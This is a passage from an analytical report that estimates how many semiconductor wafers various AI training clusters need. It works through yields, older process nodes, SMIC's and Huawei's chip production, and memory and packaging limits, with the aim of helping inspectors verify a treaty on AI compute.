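This assumes that the spares never run out, which is reasonable when the average die has about one defect and twelve spare units. If r is 0.5, an illustrative value, the usable share rises from 48 to 69 per cent at 0.09 defects per square centimetre. At 0.20 defects, it more than doubles, from 20 to 44 per cent, so spare units help more in a fab with a higher defect rate.

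The true value of r may be higher because the SXM5 version also uses only 10 of the die's 12 memory controllers and 50 of its 60 megabytes of shared cache, so the chip can survive some defects there too. If r were 0.8, the yield at 0.09 would be 86 per cent. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) models this problem in more detail by simulating failures in each core of a chip to estimate the share of chips that remain usable.

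The cloud provider Spheron writes in *NVIDIA H100 Specs* that dies unable to run 132 units can still be sold as the cheaper PCIe version of the H100, which needs only 114. NVIDIA's preliminary specifications gave the PCIe version 80 per cent of the SXM5's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so such a die would still supply 0.8 H100-equivalents, even though a yield figure for the SXM5 would count it as a failure.

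A state making chips for its own use could accept dies with more defects, since it has no customers who expect a standard product. A die with 100 working units would have roughly three-quarters of the SXM5's speed, and a secret project short of chips would have little reason to throw it away. Mixing chips of different speeds makes training harder to coordinate, but a developer could sort them into groups or use the slower ones for experiments. An inspector should therefore base the estimate on all usable dies, because counting only perfect ones may give a figure that is far too low.

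A wafer has room for 60 to 65 H100 dies, so a fab making H100s cannot get more than about 65 H100-equivalents from each wafer, however good its yield. Getting more requires a better chip design or a denser process.

### From wafers to clusters

Epoch AI combines these quantities in one formula:

wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

This matches the chain of conversions for an accelerator with one die. Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85 per cent, with larger dies near the bottom of the range. It puts packaging yield at 95 to 99 per cent for the version of CoWoS used in the H100.

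With 60 candidate dies, a die yield of 60 per cent and a packaging yield of 97 per cent, one wafer provides:

60 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 34.9 H100s

The base rate is therefore about 35 H100-equivalents per wafer started. The next table applies this rate to the three reference clusters, along with the rates at a low yield of 30 per cent and a high yield of 85 per cent. The high yield is the top of Epoch AI's range. The low yield is well below the bottom of that range and represents a struggling fab. A fab that used only perfect dies would have that yield at 0.15 to 0.18 defects per square centimetre.

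| | 30% die yield | 60% die yield | 85% die yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 17.5 | 35 | 49.5 |
| Wafers for 150,000 | 8,600 | 4,300 | 3,000 |
| Wafers for 500,000 | 28,600 | 14,300 | 10,100 |
| Wafers for 1.7 million | 97,100 | 48,600 | 34,300 |

The wafer count changes by a factor of nearly three between the low and high die yields. Packaging yield matters much less, since raising it from 95 to 99 per cent lowers the count by only about 4 per cent. Using 65 candidate dies per wafer instead of 60 would reduce every count in the table by 8 per cent.

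Packaging yield stays high partly because manufacturers test dies before joining them to anything expensive. Without such tests, a package with two dies would work only if both were good. At a 60 per cent die yield, 36 per cent of packages would work. But tests miss some faults. Using the approach of Graening and colleagues, suppose that a test catches 95 per cent of bad dies. At a true yield of 60 per cent, 62 per cent of dies would pass, and about 3 per cent of those would be faulty. Each faulty die would waste a package and the memory inside it.

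The wafers are cheap compared with the clusters they supply. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer. At that price, the 14,300 wafers for a cluster of 500,000 accelerators would cost about $250 million, compared with about $35 billion for Amazon's somewhat larger New Carlisle campus. A state with its own fab would pay much more per wafer because it would have to build and equip the plant, but the cost of each additional wafer is unlikely to deter it.

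The wafer count for the 1.7 million cluster needs a small correction because OpenAI's real fleet includes newer chips. Nvidia makes its Blackwell accelerators on the same 5 nm family of processes, with two large dies in each package. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, or about 1.26 per die. If the dies are about the size of the H100's and the yields are the same, a wafer provides about 44 H100-equivalents instead of 35. A fleet of only GB200s would need about 38,000 wafers, and a mixed fleet would need between 38,000 and 48,600. Blackwell's more complex packaging has a lower yield, which slightly reduces the gain.

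### Checking the result against Rubin

Epoch AI also publishes estimates of how many wafers the chip designers use, but these estimates rely on the same formula, so they cannot confirm the base rate. Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, separately estimated in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that one gigawatt of Rubin systems requires about 55,000 wafers on a 3 nm process and 6,000 on a 5 nm process. He also gave a figure for memory wafers, which are a separate constraint.

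To compare this with the formula, we need to convert a gigawatt into accelerators. A gigawatt of GB200s provides 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which correspond to roughly 475,000 packages at 2.1 kilowatts each, including server power. Rubin packages draw more power. Assuming 2.5 kilowatts each, a gigawatt supports 400,000 packages. Each package contains two large GPU dies, for a total of 800,000 dies.

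If those dies are about as large as the H100's and have the same yields, making them takes about 22,900 wafers. That is 42 per cent of Patel's 3 nm figure, or 32,100 fewer wafers.

Part of the gap comes from other chips, because Patel's figure covers a whole data centre's worth of Rubin systems, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* and the formula above cover only the accelerators. A Rubin system also needs central processors (CPUs) to run ordinary software, switch chips to connect the GPUs, and network chips to link the servers. Nvidia pairs one CPU with every two GPU packages. If each CPU used as much 3 nm silicon as one GPU die, the CPUs would need about 5,700 wafers. Allowing another 5,700 for switch and network chips would bring the total to 34,400.

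A lower yield could explain some of the rest. Rubin was a new product on a newer process, so its yield may well have been below 60 per cent. At 50 per cent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the total rises to about 41,200 wafers. The table shows how much of Patel's figure each part explains.

| Part of the estimate | 3 nm wafers |
|---|---|
| GPU dies, at 60% yield | 22,900 |
| CPUs, at 60% yield | 5,700 |
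| Switch and network chips, at 60% yield | 5,700 |
| Effect of reducing the yield to 50% | 6,900 |
| Unexplained | 13,800 |
| Patel's figure | 55,000 |

A quarter of the figure remains unexplained, even with a generous allowance for other chips. Patel's 6,000 wafers on the 5 nm process could supply most of the switch and network chips, in which case the unexplained part would be about 7,000 wafers larger.

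The number of unexplained wafers depends on how much power each package draws. If a Rubin package drew the same power as a GB200, a gigawatt would support 475,000 of them, and the unexplained part would shrink to about 6,000 wafers. At 3.3 kilowatts per package, it would grow to about 24,000. With 400,000 packages and the same allowance for other chips, a die yield of about 37 per cent would account for all the unexplained wafers. That yield is possible for a very large die early in production, but it is well below Epoch AI's range. Patel may also have included spare parts, or more supporting chips than this estimate does.

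The comparison limits how wrong the base rate is likely to be, but does not confirm it. If low GPU yield explained the whole gap, each wafer would provide only 14.5 good GPU dies instead of 35. If the same were true of the H100, the 150,000-GPU cluster would take about 10,300 wafers, compared with 4,300 in the base case. An inspector using the base rate would then overestimate how many GPUs a given number of missing wafers could produce. For a treaty, that is safer than underestimating it, although it could lead to false accusations.

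A violator might not have to make every chip that Patel counts. CPUs and network chips have many ordinary uses, and a treaty that tracked only AI accelerators would leave a state free to buy them. The wafers that matter most for secret production are those used for the accelerators' own dies.

Patel's figures also give a rough estimate of how much computing power a 3 nm wafer provides. He put Rubin's speed in 16-bit arithmetic at about 5,000 trillion operations a second, five times the H100's, so a gigawatt of Rubin would supply 2 million H100-equivalents. Counting only the wafers needed for GPU dies, at a yield of 60 per cent, that is about 87 H100-equivalents per wafer, and a cluster equivalent to 150,000 H100s would need about 1,700 wafers. Counting all 61,000 of Patel's logic wafers, it is 33 per wafer, and the cluster would need 4,600. The 16-bit comparison probably undervalues Rubin,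 because Nvidia designed it mainly for arithmetic with 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. A fab that could make Rubin-class dies at normal yields might therefore supply a frontier-scale training run with fewer than half the wafers that the H100 requires.

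## How many more wafers are needed on older process nodes?

TSMC uses EUV machines to make both the H100 and Rubin. Export restrictions bar ASML from selling those machines to China, and a state building a fab in secret would struggle to get one because ASML is the only maker. China or a secret fab would therefore probably have to work at 7 nm or an older node. As a baseline estimate, a 7 nm-class wafer provides about 12 H100-equivalents, compared with 35 at 5 nm, so the same cluster takes about three times as many wafers. The true multiple could be from two to eight, depending mostly on yield.

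### What changes on an older node

Transistors are larger on older nodes, so fewer arithmetic units fit on each square millimetre. Epoch AI puts the 3 nm process used for Rubin at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reaches 113 million with N+3, its most advanced process in mass production. Analysts disagree about which node N+3 belongs to. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, rated it at about 6 nm, while Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, calls it 7 nm-class. Lee reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found further progress in density but a significant efficiency gap with foreign rivals.

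Larger transistors also use more energy per operation. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much work per watt as this system. A cluster of 150,000 H100-equivalents built from GB200s draws about 125 megawatts. At the estimated ratio, one built from CloudMatrix systems would draw about 310 megawatts, which would make it harder to hide. Some of the extra power goes to the optical links between Huawei's racks, so the process node does not explain the whole difference.

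Manufacturing is harder too if the fab has no EUV machines. Its older machines use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength and cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip in one exposure. The fab therefore splits the pattern for each of these layers between several masks and exposes the wafer once for each mask, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time, so the same machines process fewer wafers a month, and it can also introduce defects. The exposures must also line up, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that the machines ASML is allowed to sell to China align them to within 1.5 nm, compared with less than 1 nm for its best machines.

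Experienced chipmakers can make multi-patterning work well, but even TSMC achieved its best 7 nm yields with EUV, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The problem eases on older nodes, and heise online considers China's own lithography machines good enough for 28 nm.

### Compute per wafer from 3 nm to 28 nm

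The table compares accelerators by peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Every row assumes a die yield of 60 per cent, so the differences come from the node and the chip's design. Packaging yield is 97 per cent, or 95 per cent for the Ascend 910C.

| Node | Accelerator | Speed of one die (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafers for 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | Nvidia Rubin | 2.5 | 87 | 1,700 |
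| 5 nm | Nvidia H100 | 1 | 35 | 4,300 |
| 7 nm | Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.40 | 17 | 8,700 |
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 11 | 13,600 |
| 14 nm | Extrapolation | 0.11 | 3.7 | 41,000 |
| 28 nm | Extrapolation | 0.04 | 1.2 | 123,000 |

The A100, from 2020, was Nvidia's last large AI chip at 7 nm. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast with a die of about the same size, so matching it with A100s takes roughly 3.2 times as many wafers. From the H100 to Rubin, speed per die rose another 2.5 times. The extrapolation divides the number of H100-equivalents per wafer by three for each further step back, to 14 nm and then to 28 nm. Nvidia's V100 provides a rough check on the 14 nm figure. It was made on a 12 nm process close to the 14 nm generation, and it has a similar die size and a peak of about 125 trillion operations a second. By the same method, it would provide about 4.4 H100-equivalents per wafer. The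 28 nm figure has no such check and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The Ascend 910C provides more compute per 7 nm wafer than the A100. Its dies are smaller, and it has about 50% more 16-bit throughput per square millimetre. Compute per wafer therefore depends on chip design as well as process node, and a newer design can recover part of the compute lost by using an older node.

Wafer counts understate the difficulty of using the oldest nodes. A cluster equal to 150,000 H100s would need about 1.4 million large dies at 14 nm and 4.3 million at 28 nm, each with its own memory and network links. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but the largest one Huawei planned for 2026 connects 8,192 chips. A 28 nm fab is a poor way to supply a frontier-scale run, even if it has wafers to spare. It is less clear whether 14 nm is also a poor choice, since the cluster would need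 41,000 wafers, only about three times the base case for 7 nm.

### The Ascend 910C in full

Each Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of 665.61 mm². The formula used for the H100 fits about 77 of them on a wafer, close to the 80 that CSIS counts. At a die yield of 40 per cent and a packaging yield of 95 per cent, with each accelerator worth 0.79 of an H100, one wafer provides:

77 × 0.40 × 0.95 ÷ 2 × 0.79 = 11.6 H100-equivalents

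This is the base rate of about 12. The next table repeats the calculation at three yields.

| | 20% die yield | 40% die yield | 60% die yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 15 | 31 | 46 |
| Ascend 910Cs per wafer | 7.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 5.8 | 11.6 | 17.3 |
| Wafers for 150,000 | 26,000 | 13,000 | 8,700 |
| Wafers for 500,000 | 86,500 | 43,300 | 28,800 |
| Wafers for 1.7 million | 294,000 | 147,000 | 98,000 |

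With perfect yields, a wafer of H100s would provide 60 H100-equivalents and a wafer of 910Cs about 30, so the older node and different design double the number of wafers needed. The 910C's lower die yield, 40 per cent instead of 60, increases that number by another factor of 1.5, to three times as many wafers.

Two of the inputs may be too favourable to Huawei. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that only about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would raise every wafer count in the table by 27 per cent. At a die yield of 20 per cent, the smallest cluster would then need about 33,000 wafers, nearly eight times as many as in the H100 base case. The 0.79 figure is also based on peak speeds. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's performance in inference (running a finished model). Using 0.6 lowers the base rate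 from 11.6 to 8.8.

Huawei has since moved to smaller dies, which are less likely to contain defects. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² and roughly half the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. About 137 of these dies fit on a wafer. By the Poisson formula, a fab with a 20 per cent yield on the 910C would get about 38 per cent on the smaller dies. Each wafer would provide about 12 H100-equivalents, compared with 6 from the 910C. This estimate leaves out the small separate dies that appear to handle the 950's input and output, so the real gain is somewhat less than double.

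In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that the 950 is slower than the 910C and suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make powerful chips in China. That may be right, but a slower chip is still a sensible choice for a fab with many defects. In *The $100 Billion Question*, TechInsights likewise expects smaller dies and advanced packaging to give Chinese designers reasonable yields.

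### The argument over reviving 7 nm

Large 7 nm fabs also exist outside China. In the March 2026 interview that supplied the Rubin estimates, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the industry could not return to 7 nm if a shortage of EUV machines held back newer nodes. He compared the A100, which performs about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with Nvidia's newer B100, which performs slightly more than 1,000 trillion. The difference is only about threefold, and some of it comes from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7 nm chip. He argued that losing perhaps half the circuitry on each wafer seemed tolerable if it meant another 50 or 100 gigawatts of chips.

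His guest, Dylan Patel, agreed that this might happen if computing became valuable enough, but thought it unlikely. He first objected to comparing the chips at 16 bits, which favours the A100. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic and its later chips for less precise numbers.

Dylan Patel's main objection concerned communication between chips. A large model runs on many chips, and DeepSeek used 160 GPUs to serve one of its models. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. If each chip does less, the developer has to spread the model over more chips, and more of the data takes the slower routes. To illustrate this, Patel compared Blackwell with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, when both generate text from large Chinese models at 100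 tokens (fragments of words) a second. He put Blackwell's advantage at about 20 times, although its arithmetic is only two or three times faster.

But as Dylan Patel himself pointed out, Hopper and Blackwell share a process node, so the twentyfold gap comes from networking, memory and design. Engineers could bring some of these improvements to a new 7 nm chip. Patel maintained that others, including some of Rubin's, would be impossible at 7 nm, but he did not estimate how much performance they account for. He also observed that any packaging technique that helps a 7 nm chip can probably help a 3 nm chip too. This matters to a company competing for customers, but a state that only wants enough compute for one secret training run can benefit from better packaging even if its rivals benefit equally.

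The example also measures inference, which makes different demands from training. When a model generates text, the chips have to reread its weights from memory for each new token and do little arithmetic with each weight, so memory and network speed limit performance more than arithmetic speed does. In the main phase of training, the chips process many thousands of tokens together. They do far more arithmetic with each weight they read, and they can exchange some data while they calculate. Large training runs still lose time to communication, but the utilisation figure in the conversion already includes that loss.

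The size of the loss in training is easier to judge from the H800, which has slower links between chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours, and an analyst cited by CSIS observed that many of DeepSeek's technical improvements suit hardware with slow links. Good engineering can evidently compensate for part of the loss from slow links. But V3 took only about 116,000 chip-days, less than 1 per cent of the 14.5 million in the reference run.

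Huawei's record in training is worse. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Immature software probably explains more of that failure than the 7 nm process does, and a state could eventually fix the software without changing its fab.

A reasonable allowance for these problems is to halve utilisation from 40 to 20 per cent, which doubles the wafers for the reference run from 13,000 to 26,000. If the whole inference gap applied to training, utilisation would be about 5 per cent and the run would need more than 100,000 wafers. But 5 per cent is far below the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assumed for H800s, so the communication argument seems to justify only roughly doubling the wafers for the main phase of training.

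The argument applies more strongly to reinforcement learning, which is mostly text generation. The earlier example, with a fifth of the operations in reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, needed 231,000 H100-equivalents, or about 20,000 wafers at the 7 nm base rate. If a 7 nm cluster reached only 2 per cent utilisation during reinforcement learning, it would need nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 60,000 wafers. The real penalty is probably smaller. No user is waiting for the answers, so a developer can have each chip work slowly on many attempts at once, which reduces how often it reads the weights for each token.

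### SMIC's capacity and yield

Huawei relies on SMIC to make its Ascend chips in China, so the two companies offer the best real test of the conversion. CSIS, citing unnamed industry sources, put SMIC's 7 nm production in early 2025 at 20,000 wafers a month and its target for the end of that year at 50,000. SMIC already had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across its 14 nm and more advanced lines, but it lacked American tools for other steps, such as etching and inspection.

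According to CSIS's sources, SMIC obtained these tools from other Chinese fabs. Two of the fabs had told American suppliers that they would use the equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. An inspector who used only SMIC's purchases to estimate its 7 nm capacity would have missed the transfer.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February 2026 Nikkei report that put China's total output of such wafers below 20,000 a month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years.

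The two figures may measure different things, since a fab can have machines installed for 45,000 wafers but process fewer than half that many. The lower figure fits better with *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), which described that capacity in July 2026 as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Outsiders' estimates for this large, closely watched manufacturer differ by more than a factor of two.

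Estimates of yield also vary widely. One of CSIS's sources said that about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on each wafer worked fully, a yield of 20 per cent. The Financial Times reported 40 per cent in February 2025. Industry sources told CSIS that this was wrong, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced speed. If so, the higher figure is more relevant to a secret project, which could use the slower dies too. IFP cites a range of 5 to 20 per cent for Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports a yield of 20 per cent for the chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, Huawei's domestic rival.

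SMIC's phone processors provide an independent check. CSIS puts their yield at 50 to 70 per cent, and Epoch AI gives the area of one of them, the Kirin 9020, as 137 mm². The Poisson formula implies that a process yielding 70 per cent at that size would yield about 18 per cent for an Ascend 910C die, and one yielding 50 per cent would yield about 3 per cent. These results match the lower estimates well. For the 910C to yield 40 per cent, the phone chip would have to yield about 83 per cent.

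The 40 per cent yield in the base rate therefore looks too high for fully working dies in early 2025. It is more defensible for a later year, since CSIS expected SMIC's yield to rise well above 20 per cent as the company gained tools and experience. It is also a cautious assumption for an inspector.

### Why reported output is so much lower than capacity

CSIS calculates what SMIC could make if it used all 50,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips. At 80 dies per wafer, that is 4 million dies, of which 800,000 would work at a yield of 20 per cent. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, so that would be enough for 400,000 a month, or 4.8 million a year. Published estimates of actual output are far lower.

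In June 2025, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimated about four times as many. The figures differ partly because the official one covers what Huawei can make "indigenously", according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), while the SemiAnalysis figure includes accelerators with dies from TSMC.

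| Estimate | Ascend accelerators in 2025 | Ascend accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | None given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | About 300,000 without foreign memory |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, mainly because about 70 per cent of the units are Ascend 950s, which are half as fast as an H100. Some reports are easy to misread because they count dies instead of accelerators. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a figure of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including dies already in stock, which is enough for at most 800,000 two-die accelerators.

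These figures are lower than 4.8 million accelerators a year for several reasons. The 50,000 wafers a month was a target for the end of 2025, and SMIC may still have been far below it in early 2026. Packaging losses of 25 per cent would reduce 400,000 accelerators a month to 300,000. Huawei also had too little high-bandwidth memory to turn all its dies into finished accelerators.

The biggest reason is that SMIC uses most of its 7 nm wafers for other chips. Huawei needs them for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and other designers compete for the rest. Patel and colleagues add that small phone chips make better business sense for SMIC because a larger share of them work.

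The reported output requires relatively few wafers. On CSIS's figures, a wafer provides 16 good dies, or eight pairs, of which six become finished 910Cs. At that rate, the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 accelerators would take about 33,000 wafers a year, or 2,800 a month, which is 14 per cent of the output of a line that makes 20,000 wafers a month. Even if SMIC had made every die for 800,000 accelerators, it would have needed only about 11,000 wafers a month.

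The same is true of Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, which includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. Making them would take about 4,600 wafers a month at a yield of 38 per cent, the lower of the 950's two possible yields, and with a quarter of packages failing. For a treaty, SMIC's unused potential to make AI dies matters more than its output, because it could multiply that output by making fewer phone chips, without new buildings or equipment.

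This evidence is more useful for checking the inputs to the conversion than its result, because nobody outside the companies knows how many Ascend dies SMIC has made. IFP pointed out in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found logic dies from TSMC, and that most production estimates were based on models of capacity. It said China might not yet have made these chips domestically in volume. A year earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers for the Ascend 910B, which has one die of the same kind. The 950 should provide clearer evidence, since Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC makes it on N+3.

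### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

US export controls were supposed to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but Huawei got around them by ordering through other companies, chiefly the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers this way, a low volume compared with SMIC's production. Government sources later told CSIS that the total was more than 2 million Ascend dies, and by September 2025 SemiAnalysis had raised its estimate to more than 2.9 million.

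Converting the number of dies into a number of wafers requires a yield for TSMC's 7 nm process. CSIS reports that about 41.5 per cent of Nvidia's large 7 nm dies were free of defects in 2020. The Poisson formula then gives about 50 per cent for the smaller Ascend die, though TSMC's yield had probably improved by the time it filled Huawei's order. It is also unclear whether the reported totals include faulty dies.

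| Assumption | Wafers for 2 million dies | Wafers for 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| Total includes faulty dies | 26,000 | 38,000 |
| Good dies only, 60% yield | 43,000 | 63,000 |
| Good dies only, 50% yield | 52,000 | 75,000 |

We can also estimate the number of wafers from their total price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. That would buy about 29,000 wafers at $17,500 each, the price TSMC charges for a 5 nm wafer, and 7 nm wafers cost less. At an illustrative $10,000 each, it would buy 50,000. Huawei therefore probably bought tens of thousands of wafers, perhaps ten times as many as SemiAnalysis first suggested.

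After packaging losses of 5 to 25 per cent, the remaining dies would be enough for accelerators equivalent to about 0.6 to 1.1 million H100s. Even the low figure exceeds the 500,000 H100-equivalents in the hidden project in *AI 2040*.

An order of 60,000 wafers was easy to overlook at a company of TSMC's size. McGuire dates the production to 2023 and 2024. Spread evenly over those two years, the order comes to 2,500 wafers a month. That is less than 2 per cent of TSMC's 7 nm production if the company made around 150,000 of these wafers a month, the rough figure Dwarkesh Patel used in his interview.

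TSMC made and invoiced all of these wafers but apparently did not know who would use them. An inspector who compared the wafers entering the fab with those leaving it would have found none missing. Detecting the order would have required recognising Huawei's design on the wafer or following the dies to their final owner. In January 2025, the US government restricted advanced production to a list of approved customers, but CSIS warns that a company on the list could still be tempted to order chips on Huawei's behalf.

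## Do memory and packaging limit output before logic wafers do?

The dies that Huawei bought from TSMC needed memory attached before they could be used for training. A count of logic wafers therefore gives the maximum number of accelerators a state could build, and a shortage of memory or packaging can make the actual number much smaller. Nvidia had this problem in 2023. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, reported that the company had ordered H100 wafers well before its suppliers could package them, and that TSMC would store the nearly finished wafers until then.

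Until the end of 2025, American chip designers were short first of packaging and then of memory. In 2026 they also ran short of 3 nm logic. Huawei's main shortage is memory.

### Memory wafers

An HBM stack consists of several memory dies on top of a base die that controls them. Copper connections called through-silicon vias run vertically through the stack. Each of the H100's five working stacks has eight memory dies and a base die, so one logic die needs 45 HBM dies beside it.

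Newer accelerators carry more memory, but they also have more logic dies. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found two logic dies and eight memory stacks in Nvidia's B200. The later B300 has taller stacks of 12 memory dies each, according to TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*. The table leaves out base dies.

| Accelerator | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Memory dies per stack | Memory dies per logic die |
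|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 48 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

Memory dies are much smaller than logic dies. Epoch AI assumes a memory stack occupies 11 by 11 mm, and about 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer by the formula used for the H100.

Not all of them end up in a working stack, because one bad die or one bad joint can ruin the whole stack. If each joint succeeds 98 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of stacks with eight memory dies survive, but only 78 per cent of stacks with twelve. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives a yield of about 70 per cent for SK Hynix, the South Korean company that leads the HBM market. That figure is for HBM3E, a slightly newer generation than the H100's memory. If it means that 70 per cent of dies end up in a working stack, the memory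 for the 150,000 cluster takes:

150,000 × 5 × 9 ÷ (0.97 × 500 × 0.70) = 19,900 memory wafers

The 0.97 is the packaging yield. The cluster therefore needs between four and five memory wafers for each of its 4,300 logic wafers.

Patel gave a lower ratio in his March 2026 interview. He estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 170,000 memory wafers, or roughly three for every logic wafer. His count of logic wafers includes those for CPUs and network chips, which lowers the ratio.

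The same method comes close to Patel's total. Rubin's memory bandwidth implies eight HBM stacks per package, and its capacity of 288 GB implies twelve memory dies in each stack. At the H100's yields, 400,000 packages would need about 113,000 wafers for HBM. The CPUs also need ordinary memory. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) puts this at 1,536 GB per CPU and estimates that HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. At a ratio of four, 200,000 CPUs would add about 73,000 wafers, for a total of 186,000, which is within 10 per cent of Patel's figure if he also counted the CPUs' memory. At a ratio of three, the total is 211,000, about a quarter above his.

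### Packaging wafers

TSMC makes the interposer, the wiring layer of a CoWoS package, on a separate packaging wafer. The number of packages per packaging wafer depends on the interposer's area.

An H100 has three memory positions on each side of its logic die, so its interposer must measure at least 48 by 33 mm, or about 1,600 mm². The study site *From Sand to Superintelligence* gives about 2,500 mm² for that generation. The earlier formula is unreliable for rectangles this large, so it is better to count how many fit on a wafer in a grid. About 31 of the smaller interposers fit, or 21 of the larger ones if they are square. The 150,000-GPU cluster therefore needs between 5,000 and 7,400 packaging wafers.

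| | 150,000 cluster | 500,000 cluster | 1.7 million cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 4,300 | 14,300 | 48,600 |
| Memory wafers | 19,900 | 66,300 | 225,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 5,000–7,400 | 16,600–24,500 | 56,500–83,500 |

Logic, memory and packaging wafers are not interchangeable. A packaging wafer carries only wiring, so it is far easier to make than a logic wafer. Patel notes that a company cannot quickly convert a logic fab to memory, or the reverse, because the two need different mixes of machines.

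### How the bottleneck moved

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value and 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only 10 per cent of advanced logic wafers. On another page, Epoch AI assumes that logic dies are made 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, rather than ten, and gives slightly higher shares: over 90 per cent for both HBM and packaging, and 12 per cent for logic.

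The method compares demand with supply. For demand, Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each designer sold, adds chips held in stock, and shifts the total back by several weeks to the time when factories used the parts. It then multiplies by the parts in each chip and allows for yield. The supply side needs a different approach for each component:

- For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up for other manufacturers.
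- For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates of TSMC's capacity.
- For HBM, it uses the market's total value, about $35 billion in 2025, because memory makers do not publish the number of stacks they sell.

The results agree well with outside estimates. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 69 per cent and TrendForce puts it at 68. The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones because they depend heavily on when Nvidia bought the parts in its stockpile.

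Quarterly figures show the bottleneck moving from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 and 99 per cent in early 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to about 85 per cent. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, partly because a B300 holds 288 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB in an H100.

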